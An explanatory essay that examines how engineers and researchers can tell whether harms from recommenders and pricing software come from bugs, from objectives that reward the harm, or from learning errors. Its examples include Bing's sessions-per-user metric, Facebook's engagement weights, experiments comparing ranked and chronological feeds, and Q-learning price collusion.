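Users per month is no use for judging an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a rise may mean that people are struggling to find an answer and a fall may mean that they have given up. Ideally it should fall only when people still finish what they came to do. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if people are satisfied and come back more often. Bing made it a key part of the measure it used to judge experiments.

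Suppose 1,000 people each use the search engine in ten sessions a month and make two queries a session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug then forces them to make 2.3 queries a session, and the total rises to 23,000. If they later lose patience and come back only eight times a month, it falls to 18,400. Judged by total queries, the bug would look good at first and bad later, whereas sessions per user would fall only once people started coming back less often.

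The Bing team would have preferred to count tasks instead of sessions but had no good way to identify them. It also had to assume that a better service would eventually bring in more users, which an experiment of this kind can't show. The team still wanted to raise revenue, but without reducing sessions per user. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a book on online experiments, explains that pursuing revenue alone could have led Bing to fill its pages with ads.

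Other Microsoft teams had the same problem. Dmitriev and colleagues report that in a Windows Store experiment, views of one type of page rose by 10% because the pages were blank and people kept trying to open them. They recommend following Twyman's law, the rule of thumb that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. Microsoft set its system to shut down experiments automatically after large unexpected improvements as well as declines.

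Old bugs are also useful for testing new metrics. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes a collection of past Bing experiments that specialists had labelled as good or bad for users, partly from user studies and feedback. Some of these experiments had bugs known to have hurt users, and a proposed metric that goes up in one of them would have rewarded the bug. The specialists avoided relying on Bing's existing metrics for the labels, because that would have favoured the measures they hoped to improve.

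### Making search worse on purpose

*Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) says that a good metric needs directionality, so that it rises when users are better off and falls when they are worse off, and sensitivity, so that an experiment can detect the change. Queries per user responded strongly to the Bing bug but in the wrong direction. Sessions per user, the metric chosen instead, should move in the right direction but is hard to measure precisely. Kohavi and colleagues found that its margin of error barely shrank as an experiment went on, so the remedy was to include more users from the start.

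*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes an experiment in which Microsoft researchers deliberately degraded search results to test how the two measures behave. The experiment ran for 47 days between January and March 2011, with 2.2 million users. One group kept the normal ranking, while the other got an older, less sophisticated model. When people in the second group searched for "yahoo email", they saw Yahoo's home page, an eHow article and a Wikipedia page ahead of anything resembling the login page they wanted.

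Queries per session rose by more than 2% on the first day. Sessions per user rose for the first three days, then gradually fell. The fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. People didn't seem to abandon the search engine altogether because of the worse results, but they used it on slightly fewer days.

The average effect was small because many people never saw a badly ranked page. The researchers looked separately at about 5,000 people who first made one of the worst-affected queries after the third week. Compared with similar users of the normal version, they had about 5% fewer sessions within days and about 20% fewer at the worst point. They made more queries for about a week, then fewer. They increasingly used the engine for easy searches, such as finding a well-known website, perhaps because they had taken their harder questions elsewhere.

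Song and colleagues advise companies not to celebrate too early when the first few days look good. The same caution applies to repairs, because engineers who fix a ranking bug and check sessions per user for only three days might see no improvement, or even a fall, and wrongly decide that the fix made things worse.

Revenue may stay misleading for much longer at a company with few serious rivals. In the United States government's antitrust case against Google, the court noted an internal study which found that the company could degrade its search quality without losing revenue, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*. Ryan Moulton, a Google ranking engineer who set up such experiments, disputed the court's reading in posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable. He said that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse and that the judge had mistaken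 large effects for small ones. But he also said he had never seen the effect on ad revenue, so his objection doesn't contradict the revenue finding. If people search less and the company earns as much as before, a bug could do lasting damage without showing up in revenue.

### The $23.7 million book about flies

The harm can also come from code that has no bug and isn't designed to maximise anything. In 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies each cost more than $1.7 million. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how he watched the prices climb daily and worked out why.

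Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, a $100 book reaches $23.7 million in about 52 rounds, or between seven and eight weeks.

Each rule made some sense by itself. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut the other sellers. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. If someone ordered the book, bordeebook would have to buy it from another seller, so it had to charge well above the competition.

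A programmer who checked either program against its rule would have found nothing wrong. The trouble came from combining them, because two such rules push prices up whenever the product of their multipliers is greater than one. With profnath's rule unchanged, even a 0.2% markup by bordeebook would have raised prices, though far more slowly. Both programs seem to have applied fixed formulas, so the failure did not come from learning, as it can in pricing software that learns from its sales. The sellers' specifications lacked a limit, such as a maximum price or an alert to a human when the price doubled.

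The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. That is still 1.270589 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's rule was apparently still running. If profnath went back to its old rule as well, the climb could start again.

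## Testing whether a recommender's objective rewards the harm

If engineers find no fault that explains the harm, they can test whether the objective itself produces it. They can change a single weight in the ranking formula and see whether the harm changes too, or they can compare the ranked feed with one that doesn't optimise for anything, usually a chronological feed. Only the company can change a weight, but outsiders can often run the comparison because some platforms let users choose a chronological feed.

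If the video site lowers the weight on watch time and extremist videos become rarer, the weight was helping to spread them. The engineers still need to check whether the model had overestimated how long people would watch those videos. If lowering the weight also reduces the launch metric, managers have a reason to restore it. Otherwise, the company was gaining nothing from the harm.

### Facebook's points for interaction

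In January 2018, Facebook reorganised its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg said that interacting with friends was better for people than passively watching videos, and that he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

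Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points and ranked posts to raise the total. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article that also draws on leaked documents, gives the values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

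Hagey and Horwitz instead report 5 points for an ordinary reply to an invitation and 30 for a "significant" one, but the two accounts otherwise agree. A comment was "significant" if it had at least about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

The company had little more than a month to choose these weights. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post. The weights therefore reflected both how much an interaction meant to people and how well it kept them posting.

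Suppose a wedding photo gets 100 likes and four long comments from friends. It earns 100 + 4 × 30 = 220 points. A provocative article gets 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and ten long comments from friends quarrelling about it. It earns 20 + 20 × 5 + 10 × 30 = 420 points. The article would earn only 126 points if the people quarrelling were strangers, so the formula did give more points to interactions between friends, but it gave a quarrel between friends as many points as a friendly conversation of the same length.

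In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all those comments were long enough to count and came from strangers, they carried the same weight as 144,000 likes.

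Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's staff found the same pattern. According to Metz, an internal analysis that November showed that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that European political parties were posting more attacks because positive posts no longer reached people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

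These reports fit the theory that the formula rewarded outrage, but they don't prove it. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and politicians who campaign negatively may be glad to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite outside research that found a 43% rise in insults and threats on political Facebook pages in Spain over 15 months. That period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in 2017, which would probably have made the pages angrier under any formula.

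### Cutting the weight on anger

Facebook later changed the weight on the angry reaction several times, which comes much closer to a test. According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), each emoji reaction counted as much as five likes in 2017. Facebook cut this to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020, it set the angry reaction to zero and the "love" and "sad" reactions to two.

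When Facebook stopped counting the angry reaction, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. One internal document reported that the change had no effect on how active users were.

A learning failure is an unlikely explanation. In 2019, data scientists found that actual rather than predicted angry reactions were "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. The system could predict those reactions perfectly and still promote the posts. The mistake was assuming that an angry reaction meant a person wanted more of the same. Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the reaction to show dislike, although doing so would bring them more of what they disliked.

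Facebook made other changes at about the same time, so this was not a controlled test of one weight. It raised the weights of "love" and "sad", and it stopped counting single-character comments, which people had been using to push posts up the feed. Some of the improvement may have come from those changes, and Merrill and Oremus don't say how large the improvement was. Angry comments also continued to earn points, so the test shows the contribution of one signal rather than the formula's full effect on angry posts.

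Removing the signal could clean up the feed without reducing activity because angry reactions were rare overall but concentrated on certain posts. According to a 2020 document, there were 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, they would have added only about 3% as many points as likes did. They could still push the posts that attracted them up the feed, while making little difference to most people's use of Facebook.

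Another of Facebook's changes met more resistance. The formula had a feature, known as "downstream MSI", that promoted posts people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this feature for political and health posts lowered the amount of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But according to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, he said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

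With the angry reaction, the ranking formula rewarded harmful posts, but the company's wider goal didn't depend on them. With reshares, the launch metric itself was an obstacle to fixing the problem. By then, managers had seen the evidence about false content and set a condition for acting on it, so the remaining behaviour was no longer an unnoticed loophole.

The same documents describe a safeguard that couldn't work on posts with very high scores. If Facebook's software classified a post as harmful, it might cut the post's score in half. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed. A test of whether the code halved the score would have passed, so it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

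Facebook mostly defended itself against the broader accusation that it is the main cause of political division. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to staff, the company argued that polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media and had fallen in some other countries where many people used it. It added that divisive posts and misinformation also circulate on messaging apps with no ranking. These are good reasons to doubt the accusation, but they don't bear on whether Facebook's formula promoted angry posts. The company also acknowledged in the memo that the 2018 change made people more likely to see posts by relatives and old classmates with extreme views.

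The company also denied that it was simply chasing attention. Facebook's reply to a documentary, *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong* (2020), said that the change had cut time on Facebook by 50 million hours a day. But Metz cites a 2019 internal note that credits MSI with raising revenue, daily users and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. The figures may cover different periods or different parts of the site. In any case, a company can give up viewing time and still maximise engagement if it measures engagement by comments instead.

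### Comparing Twitter's feed with a chronological one

Outsiders can't change a platform's weights, so Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared feeds instead in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked participants about every tweet without telling them which feed it came from.

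Participants judged the people who wrote the ranked tweets to be angrier than those who wrote the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08.

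Participants' judgments of anger or hostility might reflect their own politics, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets too. The results were similar.

The researchers also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, participants rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets that Twitter chose for them lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. It was therefore succeeding on engagement while choosing political posts that people said they wanted less, which looks more like designed behaviour than a learning failure. (Theorists model this gap as a conflict between impulsive and reflective preferences.)

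A chronological feed is an imperfect baseline, though. It gives more space to accounts that post often. It also depends on whom users follow, and Milli and colleagues point out that users may have found some of those accounts through the ranked feed. If the ranked feed had already led users to follow angrier accounts, the comparison would understate the ranking's influence. Comparing whole feeds also can't show which weight is responsible. The reply weight of 13.5 that Twitter published a few weeks later is an obvious candidate, but only Twitter could have tested it by lowering it.

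### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the survey answers to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then picked the ten highest-scoring from the 20 or so they had collected. This feed contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between the two political sides than Twitter's ranking did.

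Most of that improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other side. The new feed also did no better than Twitter's at improving how people felt about their opponents.

The researchers then tried a variation that broke ties in score by putting tweets without hostility first. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. These results come from a simulation with a very small stock of tweets, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. People might welcome civil posts from their opponents, but the stock contained few.

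### Turning off the ranking during the 2020 election

The Twitter audit recorded people's reactions immediately after each tweet. To find out whether a ranking has a more lasting effect on attitudes, researchers need to change the feed people use every day. Meta allowed academics to do this during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones.

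People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. Guess and colleagues found that these feeds showed Facebook users less uncivil content, consistent with the Twitter audit, but showed users of both platforms more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On this evidence, Facebook's ranking was promoting uncivil content but limiting content from untrustworthy sources. The test has to target a specific harm, because the same system can increase one harm and reduce another.

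A feed's ranking also depends on more than engagement. Facebook was demoting some posts throughout the election, and its 2021 memo to staff describes emergency "break glass" measures to stop harmful ones from spreading. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with a ranking that Meta had made unusually cautious, so it can't show what the engagement weights alone would have done.

Despite these changes in what people saw, the researchers found no significant effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Two related experiments reduced reshared posts and posts from politically like-minded sources. They didn't change political attitudes either, as Andrew Guess discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

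These results count against the idea that a few weeks of a different feed will noticeably change a person's politics, though the experiments could have missed effects smaller than about 0.03 standard deviations. They don't contradict the Twitter audit, because a feed can be full of posts that anger people without changing what they think of the other party three months later. Whether the objective rewards the harm depends on whether "harm" means the unpleasant feed or a lasting change in attitudes.

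### Turning the ranking on

The 2020 experiments switched off the ranked feed for people who already had one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching it on as well as off. In summer 2023, they paid X users in the United States to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

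When people moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one, their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. When people moved the other way, their views didn't change. Neither switch changed affective polarisation, which agrees with the 2020 result.

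The researchers attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. X's ranking showed people more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. Users who had just switched the ranking on began following conservative activists, who would still appear in their feeds if they later switched it off. People who had tried the ranking had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who hadn't. An experiment that only switches the ranking off may therefore miss effects the ranking had years earlier.

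Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from other users in ways that affected how they reacted. They were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't rule out others, such as a stronger desire for control.

It is also unclear whether X's engagement objective caused the political shift. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, as expected from a system that rewards engagement. But conservative posts might have done well because they attracted more replies, because of some other rule, or because of the owner's preferences. X would have to change one factor at a time to separate these explanations.

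An audit run in a single month could also get the direction of an effect wrong. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modelling study, estimates that a chronological feed lowers engagement on average but raises it in about a third of months.

### Moving only the hostile posts

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content and left the rest of X's ranking alone. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model to find posts expressing attitudes such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension then moved those posts down the feed for some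 people and added more of them for others. The experiment ran in summer 2024 with 1,256 participants, and the feed changes lasted a week.

People who saw fewer hostile posts became warmer towards the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more became colder by 2.5 degrees. The first group also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and the second reported more, but these emotional effects had gone by the end of the experiment.

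If X's objective rewarded hostile posts, hiding them should have reduced engagement, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change. Hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts in general attracted more than other kinds. The objective may therefore reward politics more than hostility. But the experiment was too small to settle the matter. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in their control group, and those who saw more reshared 1.07%, compared with 0.52%. Both differences are in the direction we would expect if the objective rewarded hostility, but either could be due to chance.

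A larger experiment tested whether such effects last. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants either kept the ordinary ranking or got one of five alternatives. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added articles from trusted news organisations.

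Taken together, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The 2020 experiments could easily have missed an effect that small. The result is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found in a week. This suggests that changing specific content has a small but repeatable effect on how people feel about the other party, whereas turning off the ranking does not.

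Under the new rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The drop on Facebook is what one would expect if the company had tuned its ranking to keep people on the site and the new rankings removed some of what kept them there. On X, people spent slightly longer with a less divisive feed, so divisiveness apparently wasn't adding to viewing time. However, X's formula counts predicted actions such as replies, so the score X maximises could have fallen even as viewing time rose.

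Participants reported slightly worse experiences overall with the less polarising feeds, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, and that the added posts may have displaced ones people valued. A company that adopted these rankings would slightly reduce users' enjoyment while slightly improving how they regard their opponents.

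### More podcasts, less variety

A recommender can also change what people consume without showing them anything hostile. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on the streaming service Spotify in spring 2019. It involved 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast there. One group saw a shelf of ten podcasts that were popular with people of the same age, gender and country. The other group saw ten that a model had chosen from each person's music listening. Both shelves were meant only to increase podcast listening.

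With the personalised shelf, people played 28.9% more podcasts. Among those who played any, individual variety was 11.5% lower. But variety across the whole group rose by 6%, because different people got different recommendations.

The researchers measured individual variety with Shannon entropy, which depends on how a person's listening is divided among categories such as comedy and sport:

variety = −Σ (share of listening in a category × natural logarithm of that share)

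Someone who listens only to comedy scores 0. Someone who splits their time equally between comedy and sport scores about 0.69, and someone who splits it equally among four categories scores about 1.39.

Holtz and colleagues say this figure doesn't show that the recommender caused people's tastes to narrow. The personalised shelf led many more people to try a podcast, and these newcomers played only about one and a half on average. A person who plays one comedy show scores 0 for variety, so adding many such people lowers the average even if nobody else's listening changes. When the researchers included everyone, counting people who played nothing as 0, the personalised shelf appeared to increase variety.

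Some narrowing is still plausible, since the objective didn't reward variety. Holtz and colleagues cite an earlier study of Spotify that found that users with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety helps keep users, a recommender judged by two weeks of podcast plays could hurt the company in the longer term.

The baseline was another recommender, which recommended the same popular podcasts to everyone in a demographic group. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of personalising recommendations compared with basing them on popularity, but a comparison with randomly chosen podcasts might have found a different effect on variety.

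### Years of use and creators who adapt

The longest of these feed experiments lasted only six months, while many people have used ranked feeds for more than a decade. Stray and colleagues think six months is long enough for users to adjust to a new ranking, because in industry experience this takes about three. But the effects of the old feed can remain after users adjust to the new one, as the X users who kept following activists illustrate. People also form opinions and friendships over years, and a small effect might fade, persist or build up in that time.

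Experiments on individual users also leave out most of how creators respond to a ranking. If a platform changes the feed for 1% of its users, a publisher has almost no reason to change what it posts, because the other 99% still have the old ranking. Both groups therefore see posts from the same supply. If years of engagement ranking have made that supply angrier, the chronological feed will contain angrier posts too, and the difference between the feeds will understate the harm.

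The Polish party that turned to attacks is an example of this. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review of the research, describes a feedback loop in which people seeking attention repeat whatever the ranking rewards, and the ranking then adapts to what they do. Stray and colleagues expect that this loop could also encourage better posts. If a whole platform promoted constructive posts, politicians and journalists might write more of them, and the benefit could be larger than in the researchers' experiment.

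To measure this, a platform would have to change the ranking for everyone in randomly chosen countries and compare what creators post there with what they post elsewhere. Facebook came close in 2018. By that September, it was using a different mixture of MSI and video in 11 countries, according to Metz. But it apparently chose those countries because MSI was performing poorly there, so differences between posts there and elsewhere could have had causes that predated the change.

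## Judging whether high algorithmic prices are learned success or error

More training usually raises a recommender's score, so a recommender that has failed to learn something scores lower than it could. This may not hold for pricing software, because one seller's profit depends on what the other sellers charge. If two shops' programs both fail to learn that undercutting the other is profitable, prices stay high and both shops earn more than they would with better software. Two programs that have learned to keep prices high together might charge the same prices and earn the same profits. The owners would be pleased in both cases, although the first pair is failing at its objective and the second is succeeding.

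Economists reserve the word "collusion" for the second pair. Sellers collude if each keeps its price high because the others would punish undercutting with low prices, leaving it worse off. The collusion is tacit if they do this without communicating. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, complain that machine-learning researchers often use the word for any price above the competitive level, which assumes that the high price is a learned success rather than an error.

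### A market with two sellers

Much of the dispute concerns a simulated market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built to find out whether simple pricing programs learn to collude. Two sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same moment, period after period. With the paper's prices multiplied by ten to look like everyday amounts, each item costs $10 to supply. If a seller charges *p* and its rival charges *r*, the share of customers who buy from that seller is:

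share = e^((20 − p)/2.5) ÷ [e^((20 − p)/2.5) + e^((20 − r)/2.5) + 1]

The 1 represents the option of buying from neither seller. A seller that cuts its price gains some customers but not all, because some prefer the other product.

The competitive price is the one at which neither seller could earn more in that period by changing its own price alone. In this market it is about $14.73. The monopoly price, about $19.25, is what a single owner of both shops would charge to earn the most in total. For every 100 customers, the formula gives these profits:

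| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $14.73 | $223 | $223 |
| Both charge $19.25 | $337 | $337 |
| First charges $16.60, second charges $19.25 | $412 | $200 |

Both sellers earn more at the monopoly price of $19.25 than at the competitive price of $14.73. But when one charges $19.25, the other can earn another $75 by cutting its price to $16.60. If both cut their prices and keep responding to each other's cuts, they end up at the competitive price.

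### How a Q-learning program sets prices

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a Q-learning program, one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. The program can charge any of 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. It keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 (15 × 15) pairs of prices the two sellers could have charged in the previous period, and a column for each price it could charge now. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation.

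In each period, the program does four things:

1. It finds the row for the prices that both sellers charged last time.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random to see how well it does.
3. It observes its profit and the rival's new price.
4. It updates the cell it has just used and leaves the others alone.

The update follows this rule:

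new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new row)

The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the latest experience gets. The discount factor, δ, sets how much the next period's profit counts compared with this period's. In the version that the paper examines most closely, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. Suppose that a cell's old estimate is $6,000, the program earns $300, and the best estimate in the new row is $6,200. The latest experience is worth 300 + 0.95 × 6,200 = $6,190, so the new estimate is 0.85 × 6,000 + 0.15 × 6,190 = $6,028.50.

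At first each program chooses every price at random. The share of random choices then falls steadily, to about 2% after a million periods. The researchers treated learning as complete when the best price in every row had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate except through their prices.

### The profit gain

To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues used an index called the profit gain:

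profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 if the sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist would. Suppose each seller would earn $223 under competition and $337 under monopoly, but actually earns $320. The profit gain is then (320 − 223) ÷ (337 − 223) = 97 ÷ 114, or about 85%. The sellers have captured about 85% of the extra profit available, and their profits are about 43% higher than under competition.

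The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. Average profit gains ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on how fast the programs learned and how long they experimented. With the settings above, the gain was 85%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

### Forcing one program to cut its price

The researchers couldn't tell from high profits alone why neither program undercut the other. Once a pair had settled on its prices, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The other program kept using the strategy it had learned.

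The other program responded by cutting its own price. For example, when both programs had been charging $17.80, the second dropped its price to about $15.40 however large the first one's cut had been. Both prices then climbed back gradually, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

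If the second program had kept charging $17.80, the first could have earned more by undercutting it in every period, and not doing so would have been a learning failure. Retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable. In the table above, a cut from the monopoly price earns an extra $75 once, but a single period in which both sellers charge the competitive price costs $114. A program that maximises its own long-run profit should therefore leave its price alone. On this reading, better learning wouldn't lower the price, so the high price is designed behaviour.

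Calvano and colleagues had another reason to believe they were seeing punishment. After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices before raising them again, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to a resting point. The researchers also tested programs that couldn't profit from punishment. When they lowered δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future profits, the profit gain fell to 16%. Up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding, because the exact competitive price wasn't among the 15 available. Programs that couldn't punish because they had no memory of past prices also made only modest gains.

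As the researchers reduced δ further, the profit gain unexpectedly rose slightly, although programs that ignore the future have even less reason to keep prices high. They attributed the rise to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

### How poor learning can raise profits

Critics think side effects of this kind may explain much more of the result. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied programs that maximise only current-period profit, for which collusion makes no sense. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that prices in that study fell to the competitive level if the programs also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged, by working out what each would have earned. Q-learning updates only its estimate for the price it charged. Suppose a program tries $16.60 while its rival happens to be charging even less. It earns little,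 lowers its estimate for $16.60, and may not try that price again after the rival returns to $19.25. Abada and Lambin also traced high prices to poor exploration.

In their reply, *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), the 2020 team of Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues concede part of this. They accept that programs sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible, and call this "spurious" collusion. An earlier version, *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, says that the programs in the Asker study explored mechanically, whereas programs that explore at random learn to collude genuinely.

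In mechanical exploration, every estimate starts far too high. Each price the program tries earns less than its estimate, so the program moves on to another and stops when it finds one that still looks better than the rest. In the 2020 paper's test of this method with random exploration switched off, the programs colluded "almost perfectly". The crudest way of exploring therefore produced some of the highest profits, and a firm that chose its software by profit would have preferred it.

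Simpler software can make a different mistake. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that programs which only estimate demand and then choose the best price can keep prices high without any punishment. One way this can happen is that a program leaves its rival's price out of its demand estimate. In the market above, if both sellers raise their prices from $14.73 to $19.25, each one's sales fall from about 47 customers in 100 to about 36. The program would attribute this small drop to its own price increase alone, but if only its own price had risen, it would have kept about 13 customers. The error can't be detected from the sales data as long as the two prices move together.

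An increase in profit after a firm installs pricing software doesn't show that the software has learned well. Even random prices produce a sizeable gain in this market, because most of the 15 prices are above the competitive one. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) gives a benchmark of about 40% for prices chosen uniformly at random. One modern learning method in the same paper passed 80% in about 5,000 periods, but it did so simply by charging high prices whatever its rival did, so any competent competitor could have taken its customers.

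### Which price cuts would have paid?

The forced cut seemed to rule out errors like these, but it tests only one way of cheating. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) argue that close study of Q-learning often fails to find the kind of collusion that would worry a competition authority. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the three also showed that programs can produce the same pattern of cut, retaliation and recovery without having learned a sound strategy. To be sure that a strategy is sound, a researcher would have to check every possible departure from the agreed price. They managed this for a market with two prices.

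Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the market from the original 2020 study and confirmed its result: a one-period price cut brought retaliation and was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then froze one program and calculated the best long-run plan against it, allowing for all its reactions. That plan would have raised the other program's profit by 17.5% on average. Both programs were already doing as well as they could in only one pair.

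Their other tests also suggest that the price cuts are not deliberate punishment. When they forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps the rival, the rival usually cut its price, just as it did after being undercut. Epivent and Lambin had found this first. They also matched the trained programs against a scripted opponent that would charge the high price until it was undercut and then compete forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it.

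In 89% of pairs, the two programs returned to their usual prices from any starting point. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92% of their simulations and took it as a sign that the programs could restart cooperation after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take it as a sign that the recovery isn't a response to cheating, since it would follow any change in price. The second reading explains more of the evidence, including the reaction to price rises. However, a colluding seller may have reason to punish every departure from the usual price, so that reaction alone doesn't settle the question, though the 17.5% is harder to reconcile with collusion.

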